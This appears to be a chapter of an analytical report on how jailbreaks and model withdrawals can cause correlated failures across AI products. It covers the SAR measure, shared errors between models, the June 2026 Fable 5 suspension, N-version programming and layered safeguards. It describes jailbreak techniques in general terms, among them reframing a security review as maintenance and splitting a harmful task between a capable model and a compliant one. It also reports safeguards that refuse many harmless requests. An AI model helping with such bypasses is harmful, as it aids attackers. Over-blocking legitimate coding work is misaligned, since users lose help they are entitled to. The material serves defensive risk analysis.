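A group of eight models has an SAR of one eighth if one attack breaks them all, and 1 if every model needs its own attack. A low SAR means that the models share weaknesses. A group can have a low SAR even if no single attack breaks every member, and a simple transfer test would miss this.

Calculating SAR is a version of the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest overlapping sets that together contain everything. Here, each set is the group of models that one attack breaks. No known method solves every large case of this problem quickly. Calculating SAR is even harder because nobody has a list of all possible attacks, so researchers have to search for the sets as they go.

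Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy method, which takes the best step available each time without planning ahead:

1. Search for one attack that breaks as many as possible of the models still standing.
2. Count that attack and remove the models it broke.
3. Repeat until the chosen share of the group has fallen. If no joint attack works, attack one remaining model on its own, and set it aside if that fails too.

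The greedy method can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose one attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3, a second breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy method starts with the third attack because it breaks the most models, and then needs the other two to reach models 1 and 6. It uses three attacks, although the first two alone break all six models.

The error has a limit. Let *k* be the true minimum and *τ* the number of models to break. If every search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction *α* of the number of models the best possible attack would have broken, the greedy method uses at most

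*k*(1 + ln *τ* / *α*)

attacks. For all of eight models and a perfect search, this is about three times the minimum. Nobody can observe *α*, however, and a weak search may miss attacks that break many models at once. The method's count is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, and the models may be easier to break together than it suggests.

### What distillation did to the count

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Groups with more varied designs and training took more attacks to break. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on the labels one teacher program had given to 240,000 images. After this training, it took fewer attacks to break 85% of the group, although the programs were not noticeably easier to break individually.

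The researchers then tested two groups of distilled language models. One had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained every model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they counted the attacks needed to get all the models in a group to comply with a harmful request, and averaged the counts over 100 requests.

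| Group | Attacks needed before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Breaking only half of the models was much easier. In the group of eight, it took about two attacks before distillation and 1.4 at the end.

The fall doesn't prove that the students inherited their teachers' weaknesses, because fine-tuning often weakens refusals whatever the training data. A model that already answers the plain request counts as broken without any attack, so a group can need fewer attacks just because its members have become easier to break. In a separate test on ten small models, the models' average individual resistance fell by 5.3%, while the group's SAR for breaking 85% of them fell by 15.0%. This suggests that the weaknesses also became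 more alike. Training each model in a group on a different teacher would be a better test, since it would keep the effects of fine-tuning but remove the shared source.

The experiments also differed from attacks on the products most people use. All the models were open-weight, and most were small. The main attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker could see the probabilities a model calculates as well as its replies. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with an attack that used only the replies, but they tried it on far fewer requests. None of the models had a developer's classifiers protecting it.

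The researchers searched for new attacks for each harmful request, so an average of 1.7 attacks doesn't mean that two universal jailbreaks would break the whole group for every request. SAR also counts attacks without accounting for how hard each one is to find, and two easy jailbreaks may take less effort than one hard one. It also gives every model equal weight, though breaking one widely used Claude model could matter more than breaking several obscure ones. Weighting models by the number of products that rely on them would make SAR more useful to a regulator.

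### How often language models make the same mistakes

The largest body of data on correlated failure between language models concerns wrong answers to test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options each. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a harder test with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

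Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. In one surprisingly close pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with random model choice, about 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them independently.

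Two good models will often be right together by chance, so researchers have to correct for accuracy. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models are actually right or wrong together on 91% of the questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounting for how confident each model is. They too found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

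*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that these corrections ignore how hard the questions are. Suppose half the questions are so easy that two models always get them right, and on the rest each model has an independent 50% chance of being right. Both models are 75% accurate, so the formula predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of the questions. The actual figure is 75%, which gives a score of 0.33, although neither model influences the other and they share no particular weakness.

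When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in the data that Kim's team had used, the excess correlation shrank for most pairs of models and became slightly negative for some. They also found that this correction can hide real similarity. Researchers usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so if all the models are alike, the questions they miss because of a shared weakness look hard. OpenAI's models appeared almost uncorrelated when the team studied them alone, but correlated once it added other companies' models. For the leading closed models, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether shared errors came from hard questions or from real similarity between the models.

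Estimating how many products will fail on the same day doesn't require knowing why their models fail together, but choosing a remedy does. Training models on more varied data may remove a shared blind spot, but it won't help much with questions that are hard for any model.

A later paper, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), tries to handle the objection by comparing each pair of models with a baseline drawn from all the other models in the study. If nearly every model tends to give a certain wrong answer, that shared error counts little toward the similarity of any pair. The study also asks each model the same question several times, since its answers may vary. The baseline still depends on which other models are in the study, so it doesn't fully solve the problem that Jo's team identified.

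### Why shared errors are not yet shared jailbreaks

There are several reasons not to take a correlation from these studies and put it into the formula for the 1,000 products.

A model that gets a science question wrong usually lacks the knowledge or makes a mistake in reasoning. A jailbroken model may know the answer, but its developer has trained the model to withhold it. Two models could have most of the same gaps in knowledge but have learned to refuse in different ways.

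Test questions are also fixed, while attackers keep changing their requests until one works. An attacker may therefore find one of the rare prompts that break both models even if the correlation on ordinary questions is low. A high correlation on test questions doesn't give the attacker such a prompt either.

Shared mistakes and shared jailbreaks also follow different trends. More capable models make more similar mistakes, but a jailbreak template that an independent researcher tried on 23 models worked on most of the older ones and failed on several of the newest. A model's resistance seems to depend less on its capability than on how much its developer invests in safeguards, which varies from company to company. Many products also use classifiers to block jailbreaks, and the studies of wrong answers didn't test these.

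The findings are more directly relevant to deployers that use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. A model that filters an assistant's replies could similarly favor replies like its own. But the judges marked answers as right or wrong, which is a different task from spotting dangerous content.

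To measure how strongly jailbreak successes are correlated across models, researchers would need to run the same large set of jailbreaks against many models and the products built on them, and record every success and failure. FAR.AI has done something like this on a small scale, and its results suggest that cheap jailbreaks seldom carry over from weakly defended models to strongly defended ones. A deployer using both Claude and GPT would most want to know the correlation between those two, but the results give no estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the search found no universal jailbreak for either.

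## What happened when one reported jailbreak took a model offline

In the worked example of 1,000 products, a product broke when attackers jailbroke it and used it to do harm. A product can also stop working because somebody withdraws the model it runs on. In June 2026, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 this way after researchers reported a jailbreak that got the model to do one narrow kind of task.

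### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, got past Fable 5's safeguards within days. According to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary. Fortune (2026) relays a different account from an unnamed source, who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least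 five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 pm Washington time on 12 June, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 pm it received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

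The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The company suspended both models for everyone, including customers who used Fable 5 through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script sent the model a greeting every minute, logged the first failure at 9:59 pm.

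The government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the three clouds as quickly as possible.

### What the Amazon researchers found

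Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to assess Amazon's report. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave code with known or deliberately planted flaws to Fable 5. The model refused an open request for a security review but helped when they presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

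Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She also told a reporter that the scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code", which shows that an attack is possible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). The same answers can therefore help an attacker.

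Anthropic does call the Amazon technique a jailbreak, but a minor one. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request in disguise is less likely to get through. Anthropic says the technique falls within this safety margin. A more serious jailbreak would unlock clearly harmful abilities.

Anthropic based this judgement on tests of other models. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself gives them nothing new, because the tests that Anthropic describes cover only the flaws in the report, and Fable 5 might outperform the other models on code with subtler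 flaws.

Moussouris is a well-qualified judge, but Anthropic picked her. She has said that Anthropic isn't paying her, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls, though Moussouris notes that they hadn't read Amazon's report.

### The case for the order

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model" and imposed the controls reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

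Officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, Haiku's ability to reproduce the exploit matters little, because the danger is that someone who gets past one of Fable 5's safeguards might get past the rest and reach abilities that Haiku doesn't have.

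In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that nobody could release new models if every developer had to withdraw one over such a finding. The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model, but Nolan's source said the demand came without any earlier sign of a national security concern.

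At least one Democrat, Senator Mark Kelly, agreed with the administration, according to Steptoe. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be warranted, but that decisions need a transparent process with consistent standards.

The government's case would be much stronger if foreign attackers had already used the jailbreak. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a Semafor news report, Albergotti (2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti couldn't establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

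Fortune's account of the Semafor report added a suspicion that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. Albergotti's article mentions only access to Mythos, and someone with access to that less restricted model might not need a jailbreak of Fable 5. The suspicion could be correct, but the only public evidence for it is a single anonymous source.

### The fix and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

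The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle the same request disguised differently. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate.

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many users, because honest programmers far outnumber attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of which use the reported technique, and the classifier stops 99 of those. If it also wrongly flags an additional one in 200 harmless requests, it diverts about 5,000 harmless requests a day, or roughly 50 for every attack it stops. Those users still get answers, but from a weaker model.

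Moussouris had predicted this trade-off. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that ordinary defensive work now triggered the classifier, and that most organisations would never qualify for the less restricted Mythos 5. Users had already found Fable 5 too restrictive at its first release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris was right that blocking the technique would hinder legitimate work, though wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block it. How much it hinders that work is hard to judge without the rate of false alarms.

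### Which customers had a substitute

GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, offered Fable 5 as one of several models in its coding assistant, Copilot. The model was off by default for business customers. On 12 June, GitHub suspended it across all versions of Copilot (GitHub, 2026). Copilot lost its newest model but kept working, because Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 stayed available. GitHub turned Fable 5 back on when Anthropic restored it on 1 July.

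Software that called Fable 5 directly could fare worse. Willison's script got an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8, but nothing redirected the request. A programmer who saw the message could change the model's name in a minute, but a product with no automatic fallback would have kept failing until someone made that change.

Some companies may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns about software that automatically adopts the latest model. It adds that a company may have to check its data rules, promises to customers and testing requirements before it switches to another model. The company may therefore be unable to use a substitute the same day, even if the substitute works technically.

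Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation technology, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion had reason to describe its losses as grave because it was seeking a court's help, and it had been able to use the model for only three days. Even so, a small firm could have rebuilt its product around abilities that older models lacked.

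Cheong and Applegate report in *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project* that Sean McDonnell, a British business owner, lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of a project but had a backup plan.

Security teams using Mythos 5 had no equal substitute if Anthropic is right that it finds software flaws more effectively than any other model. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities that it later fixed. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy, warned that weaker defences abroad would also hurt the United States, because American banks depend on foreign banks.

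Nobody seems to have counted the products that stopped working. Greenberg Traurig and Steptoe described possible failures rather than recorded ones. The research firm Gartner judged the immediate impact limited, though its *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy* called reliance on a single model a "fatal liability". Both judgements can be right, since most customers could fall back on older models this time but might not always be able to.

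### Loss of service as a correlated failure

When a developer withdraws a model, every product that needs it and has no substitute stops working at once. This is a correlated failure even if no one has attacked any of those products. It resembles the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which was also caused by a supplier's own action, although Anthropic acted deliberately and under a legal order.

A jailbreak that threatens only a few products can therefore interrupt many more if the developer withdraws the model. Suppose that 1,000 products run on one model, and that a new jailbreak is useful only against the 50 that edit code. If half of those have protections that stop it, attackers can exploit 25 products. If the developer then withdraws the model for 18 days and 700 products switch automatically to another, the remaining 300 stop working, including many that have nothing to do with code. Together,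 those 300 lose 5,400 days of service.

A deployer's filters, refund limits and human approvals don't help when the model goes offline. Only a substitute that the same order doesn't cover would help. Mythos 5 couldn't serve as a backup for Fable 5 because the two share an underlying model and the government restricted both.

Service can be restored after a model is withdrawn, but nobody can take back instructions that an attacker has already copied. A government that doesn't yet know how serious a jailbreak is may therefore reasonably prefer withdrawal, which does the least damage while few products depend on the model. But someone who wants to disrupt a rival's product could exploit this caution by reporting a jailbreak that looks worse than it is. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

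Products that run an open-weight model on their own computers are much less exposed to this kind of failure, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### Why the case is weak evidence on universal jailbreaks

The Fable 5 suspension shows that the response to a jailbreak can take many products offline, but it gives little evidence of how many products attackers could damage with a universal jailbreak. The reported technique unlocked one kind of task, and neither Anthropic nor its outside testers had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the time the model returned. FAR.AI's automated search didn't find one either.

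The case also provides little evidence about whether jailbreaks transfer between models. Other models could find the same flaws without any bypass, so their success doesn't mean that the technique defeated their safeguards. The public accounts describe no test of the technique in products such as Copilot, so it is unknown whether the jailbreak carries over to downstream products.

No one has publicly shown that the jailbreak caused broad harm. This is only slightly reassuring, since attackers had three days to use it before the shutdown and victims of a cyber attack may not discover it for months. The short period also limits what the case shows about dependence on a model, because few companies could have built an essential service on Fable 5 by 12 June, and those that had could usually return to the model they had used the week before. The losses might be much larger if a developer had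 to withdraw a model that thousands of products had relied on for a year, especially if the order covered its older models too.

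## Whether using different models reduces the risk

GitHub's Copilot kept working while Fable 5 was offline because it also offered other models. Keeping a substitute is one of four ways to use different models as protection, and each prevents a different kind of failure.

### Four kinds of diversity

Using different models can limit how many companies lose money to a jailbreak in the same week. If half of all shoe shops build their assistants on Claude and half on GPT, a jailbreak that works only on Claude exposes half the shops. The shops that use Claude are still unprotected, and if the jailbreak also works on GPT, every shop is exposed.

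A single product can keep a substitute model ready and switch to it when the usual one goes offline. This prevents a loss of service but not the first jailbreak, since the deployer switches only after noticing a problem. The substitute may also be easier to jailbreak. A substitute from the same developer was enough in June 2026, but it would be useless if an order or outage affected all of that developer's models.

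A single product can send the same question to several models and compare their answers. A bank's software might send an invoice to three models and pay only if at least two classify it as genuine. This catches a mistake or a prompt injection that affects one model, but not one that affects most of them.

Finally, a deployer can put one company's filter around another company's model, so that a jailbreak has to defeat both. This doesn't stop attacks that both miss, and it adds no protection against actions the filter doesn't look for, such as issuing an unjustified refund.

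The share of large companies running three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%, according to Messer's *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (2026). A survey by F5, which sells networking and security products, found that organisations use seven models on average and that 52% chain or orchestrate several, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). But each model in a chain usually handles a different step, so one compromised model can spoil the result. These figures don't show how many products could keep working if a model failed.

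### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

All four kinds of diversity work best if separately made systems fail independently. Software engineers once hoped to rely on this in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently in one case per 1,000, the majority fails in about three cases per million.

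*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that hope. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program they had checked thoroughly.

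Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. The actual count was 1,255. In two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The programs contained 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the shared faults found in the early analysis all involved programs from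 both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places.

Most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other applications. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless.

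### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

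Different coding tools often made the same mistakes. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, both programs failed exactly the same tests.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted failed 131 times. But much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting therefore protects a deployer that might unknowingly pick a bad program, but helps less if the deployer can test the programs first.

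*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) supports this reading. Programs from twelve models were right 88% of the time on average. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups that mixed models did better than groups of programs from one model, but even the best pair reached only 97%, compared with 98% for the best single model.

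### What this implies for models trained on similar data

AI models share so much training data that they may have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. Ghanem argues that having different suppliers is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent. The suppliers may also have built on the same open-weight model or distilled their models from the same teacher model.

Data from Kim and colleagues suggest that changing supplier may achieve little, because most of the overlap in models' wrong answers was present whichever companies made them. After adjustment for differences in accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than two models from different companies on one set of tests, and about seven points more often on another.

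Using different models may protect better against jailbreaks than against ordinary mistakes, because developers differ in their safety training. FAR.AI found that low-effort jailbreaks seldom carry over to strongly defended models, but this is evidence only that some models are better defended than others. It doesn't show that two strongly defended models have different weaknesses.

Ghanem also points out that an independent check doesn't have to come from a second AI model. Pairing an AI model with a fixed rule in ordinary software, such as a refund limit, is likely to work better than pairing it with another AI model, at least in the cases the rule covers.

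### What it costs to ask several models

A company that sends every request to three similarly priced models pays about three times as much as it would for one, and has to wait for the slowest answer. It also has to decide what to do when the answers conflict.

Suppose a jailbreak has an independent 10% chance of working on each of three models. If the product passes on an answer from any model that gives one, the attacker succeeds 27% of the time, which is worse than with a single model. If at least two models must answer, the attacker succeeds 2.8% of the time, and if all three must answer, 0.1%. But stricter rules also block more honest users. If each model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, a product that needs all three to answer refuses nearly 6%. If the models share weaknesses, the stricter rules would protect less than these figures suggest.

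Many products avoid the expense by using a router, software that picks one model for each request. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested whether a router could reduce harmful answers by picking the safest model each time. They trained it on some categories of harmful request and tested it on others, because a real safeguard has to handle requests unlike those in its training.

The router was only slightly safer than using whichever model had looked safest in training. With two models to choose from, it reduced harmful answers from 23.0% to 22.3% on average. With 44 models, it reduced them from 11.3% to 8.2%. In most of the smaller groups, the router sent every request to the model that the deployer would have picked anyway. However, the model that gave the fewest harmful answers also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

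Routing requests between models to save money can make a product less safe. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes a test in which routers chose between GPT-4o and the small open-weight model Mistral 7B. The routers sent most harmful requests to Mistral, which complied with all of them, whereas GPT-4o refused undisguised harmful requests. Both models are old, but the problem could recur wherever routers select models by cost and difficulty without accounting for safety. Customers may believe that a well-protected model is answering when a weaker one is.

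### Safeguards that miss the same requests

A second safeguard helps only with requests that get past the first. If two safeguards each miss a share *p* of harmful requests, and their misses have the correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful requests get through both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. The second safeguard still nearly halves the number of successful attacks, but a deployer that assumed independence would expect it to stop nine out of ten of the attacks that get past the first.

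In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether different types of safeguard fail on the same harmful requests. They put seven safeguards around two small open-weight models and attacked each safeguard with 100 harmful requests, adapting the attack to the safeguard. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. But two separate attack runs on the main model without any safeguards also succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without safeguards. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that particular safeguards share a special weakness, or that mixing types of safeguard makes their failures much more varied.

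One safeguard, a separate classifier, provided most of the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack got past the classifier more often, 19% of the time.

The combined safeguards also refused far too many harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected the full set to refuse 60% of harmless test requests, based on each safeguard's individual rate, but it refused 83%. Some of the test requests were harmless counterparts of dangerous ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Even so, a deployer who tests each safeguard separately can't predict how many harmless requests they will refuse together.

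The study mixed types of safeguard and didn't isolate the effect of buying from a different maker. An outside maker might avoid a blind spot in the developer's own training, but it usually has access only to the text, so it can't tune its classifier to the model's internal activity the way OpenAI does. A strong outside classifier is probably worth adding if it blocks attacks that the developer's safeguards miss, which is hard to predict from who made it.

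### When more models help the attacker

Each additional model gives someone seeking dangerous instructions another chance to find weak safeguards, and FAR.AI's cost estimates show that some models are cheap to jailbreak. An attacker can also do more with several models than with any one of them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined a capable model that refuses malicious requests with a weaker one that tends to comply but lacks the skill. When asked for working programs with a deliberate security hole, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. For scripts that attack other computers, the best combination succeeded about 22% of the time and the best single model 11%.

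No one had to jailbreak the stronger model, because it gave only help that looked harmless. Testing each model separately would have missed the danger. Another AI model judged whether the programs worked, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but a rise from 3% to 43% is too large to dismiss. Combinations with more capable models mostly succeeded more often.

Later work supports this conclusion. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless answers from a well-protected one could close about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading model on tasks related to chemical weapons.

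Real offenders also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company was increasingly stopping people who appeared to do so. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's wider operation ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own computers, but OpenAI can't show that another model took over the planning. OpenAI found little sign that the campaign had reached many people.

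These are strong reasons to worry about capable models with poor safeguards, but weaker reasons for shops and banks to use the same model. Attackers can choose any publicly available model, including those no business uses. If every deployer switched to Claude, people could still download DeepSeek. Deployers add to this danger mainly when their money funds the continued development of a poorly protected model, or when their products expose it to people who wouldn't have looked for it.

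### One strong model or ten average ones

Suppose 1,000 products could either all use one very well protected model, which has a 1% chance of being broken in a given year, or be split equally among ten models whose chances average 5%. As in the earlier worked example, when a model breaks, all the products built on it break too.

| | One model at 1% | Ten independent models at 5% | Ten models at 5%, with 30% of the risk in common |
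|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of products broken | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that at least one model breaks | 1% | 40% | 31% |
| Chance that at least half the products break | 1% | 0.006% | 1.5% |

For dangerous information, the strong model is much better if attackers can't get that information elsewhere, because the chance that at least one model is jailbroken falls from 31% or 40% to 1%. If an open-weight model would help them equally well, the choice makes little difference.

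The strong model is also better when losses from theft simply add up. If each broken product costs £10,000, the expected loss is £100,000 a year with the strong model and £500,000 with the ten models.

Ten models can be better than one strong model when the main concern is that most products fail together, as with banks' payment systems. Suppose that the failure of at least half the products causes a wider breakdown, on top of the £10,000 loss for each product. If the ten models are independent, their expected loss is lower than the strong model's when the breakdown costs more than about £40 million. If a tenth of their risk is shared by all ten, this threshold is about £80 million. If more than a fifth is shared, the strong model is better even for this kind of harm, because a jailbreak that works on all ten models is more likely than one that works on the strong model.

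Nobody knows what the common part is for today's leading models. The comparison gives the same result if the percentages are the share of the year in which each model has an unfixed jailbreak, which is about four days for the strong model and 18 days for each of the others.

An average of 5% can also come from very unequal models, such as nine at 1% and one at 41%. The weak one then accounts for most of the risk. If its products moved to the other nine, the expected number of broken products would fall from 50 to 10. That is as low as with one strong model, and if the nine are independent, there is almost no chance that half the products would break together. A market with several well-protected models can have both strength and variety. Even two independent models at 1% would reduce the chance of every product breaking from 1% to 0.01%.

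None of these calculations covers the withdrawal of a model that has no known universal jailbreak. Fable 5 resisted FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, yet every customer lost access to it for more than two weeks. A product needs a tested substitute in case its usual model is withdrawn, however well protected that model is, and the substitute should preferably come from another developer. Greenberg Traurig advised affected companies to check their routing rules and what their software does when a model is unavailable. Deployers should also find out how easily someone could jailbreak the substitute, since an attacker who can make the main model fail may be able to force a switch to it.

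### Who could bring diversity about

A deployer has some reason to use a different model from its rivals. If its model breaks while theirs keep working, it can get help from a security firm without queuing. But it usually can't see which models its rivals use, and choosing a rarer one doesn't by itself lower the chance of a successful attack on it. A rarer model may even raise that chance if deployers prefer the popular one partly because its developer spends more on safeguards.

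The extra work, by contrast, is certain, because the deployer has to test its instructions and filters on another model and repeat the tests whenever either model changes. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. When a bank's payments stop along with everyone else's, the failure also hurts workers who don't get their wages and firms waiting for money. The bank has little reason to consider those losses when it chooses a supplier. Its managers may also find it easier to explain a failure that hit the whole industry than one that hit only their bank.

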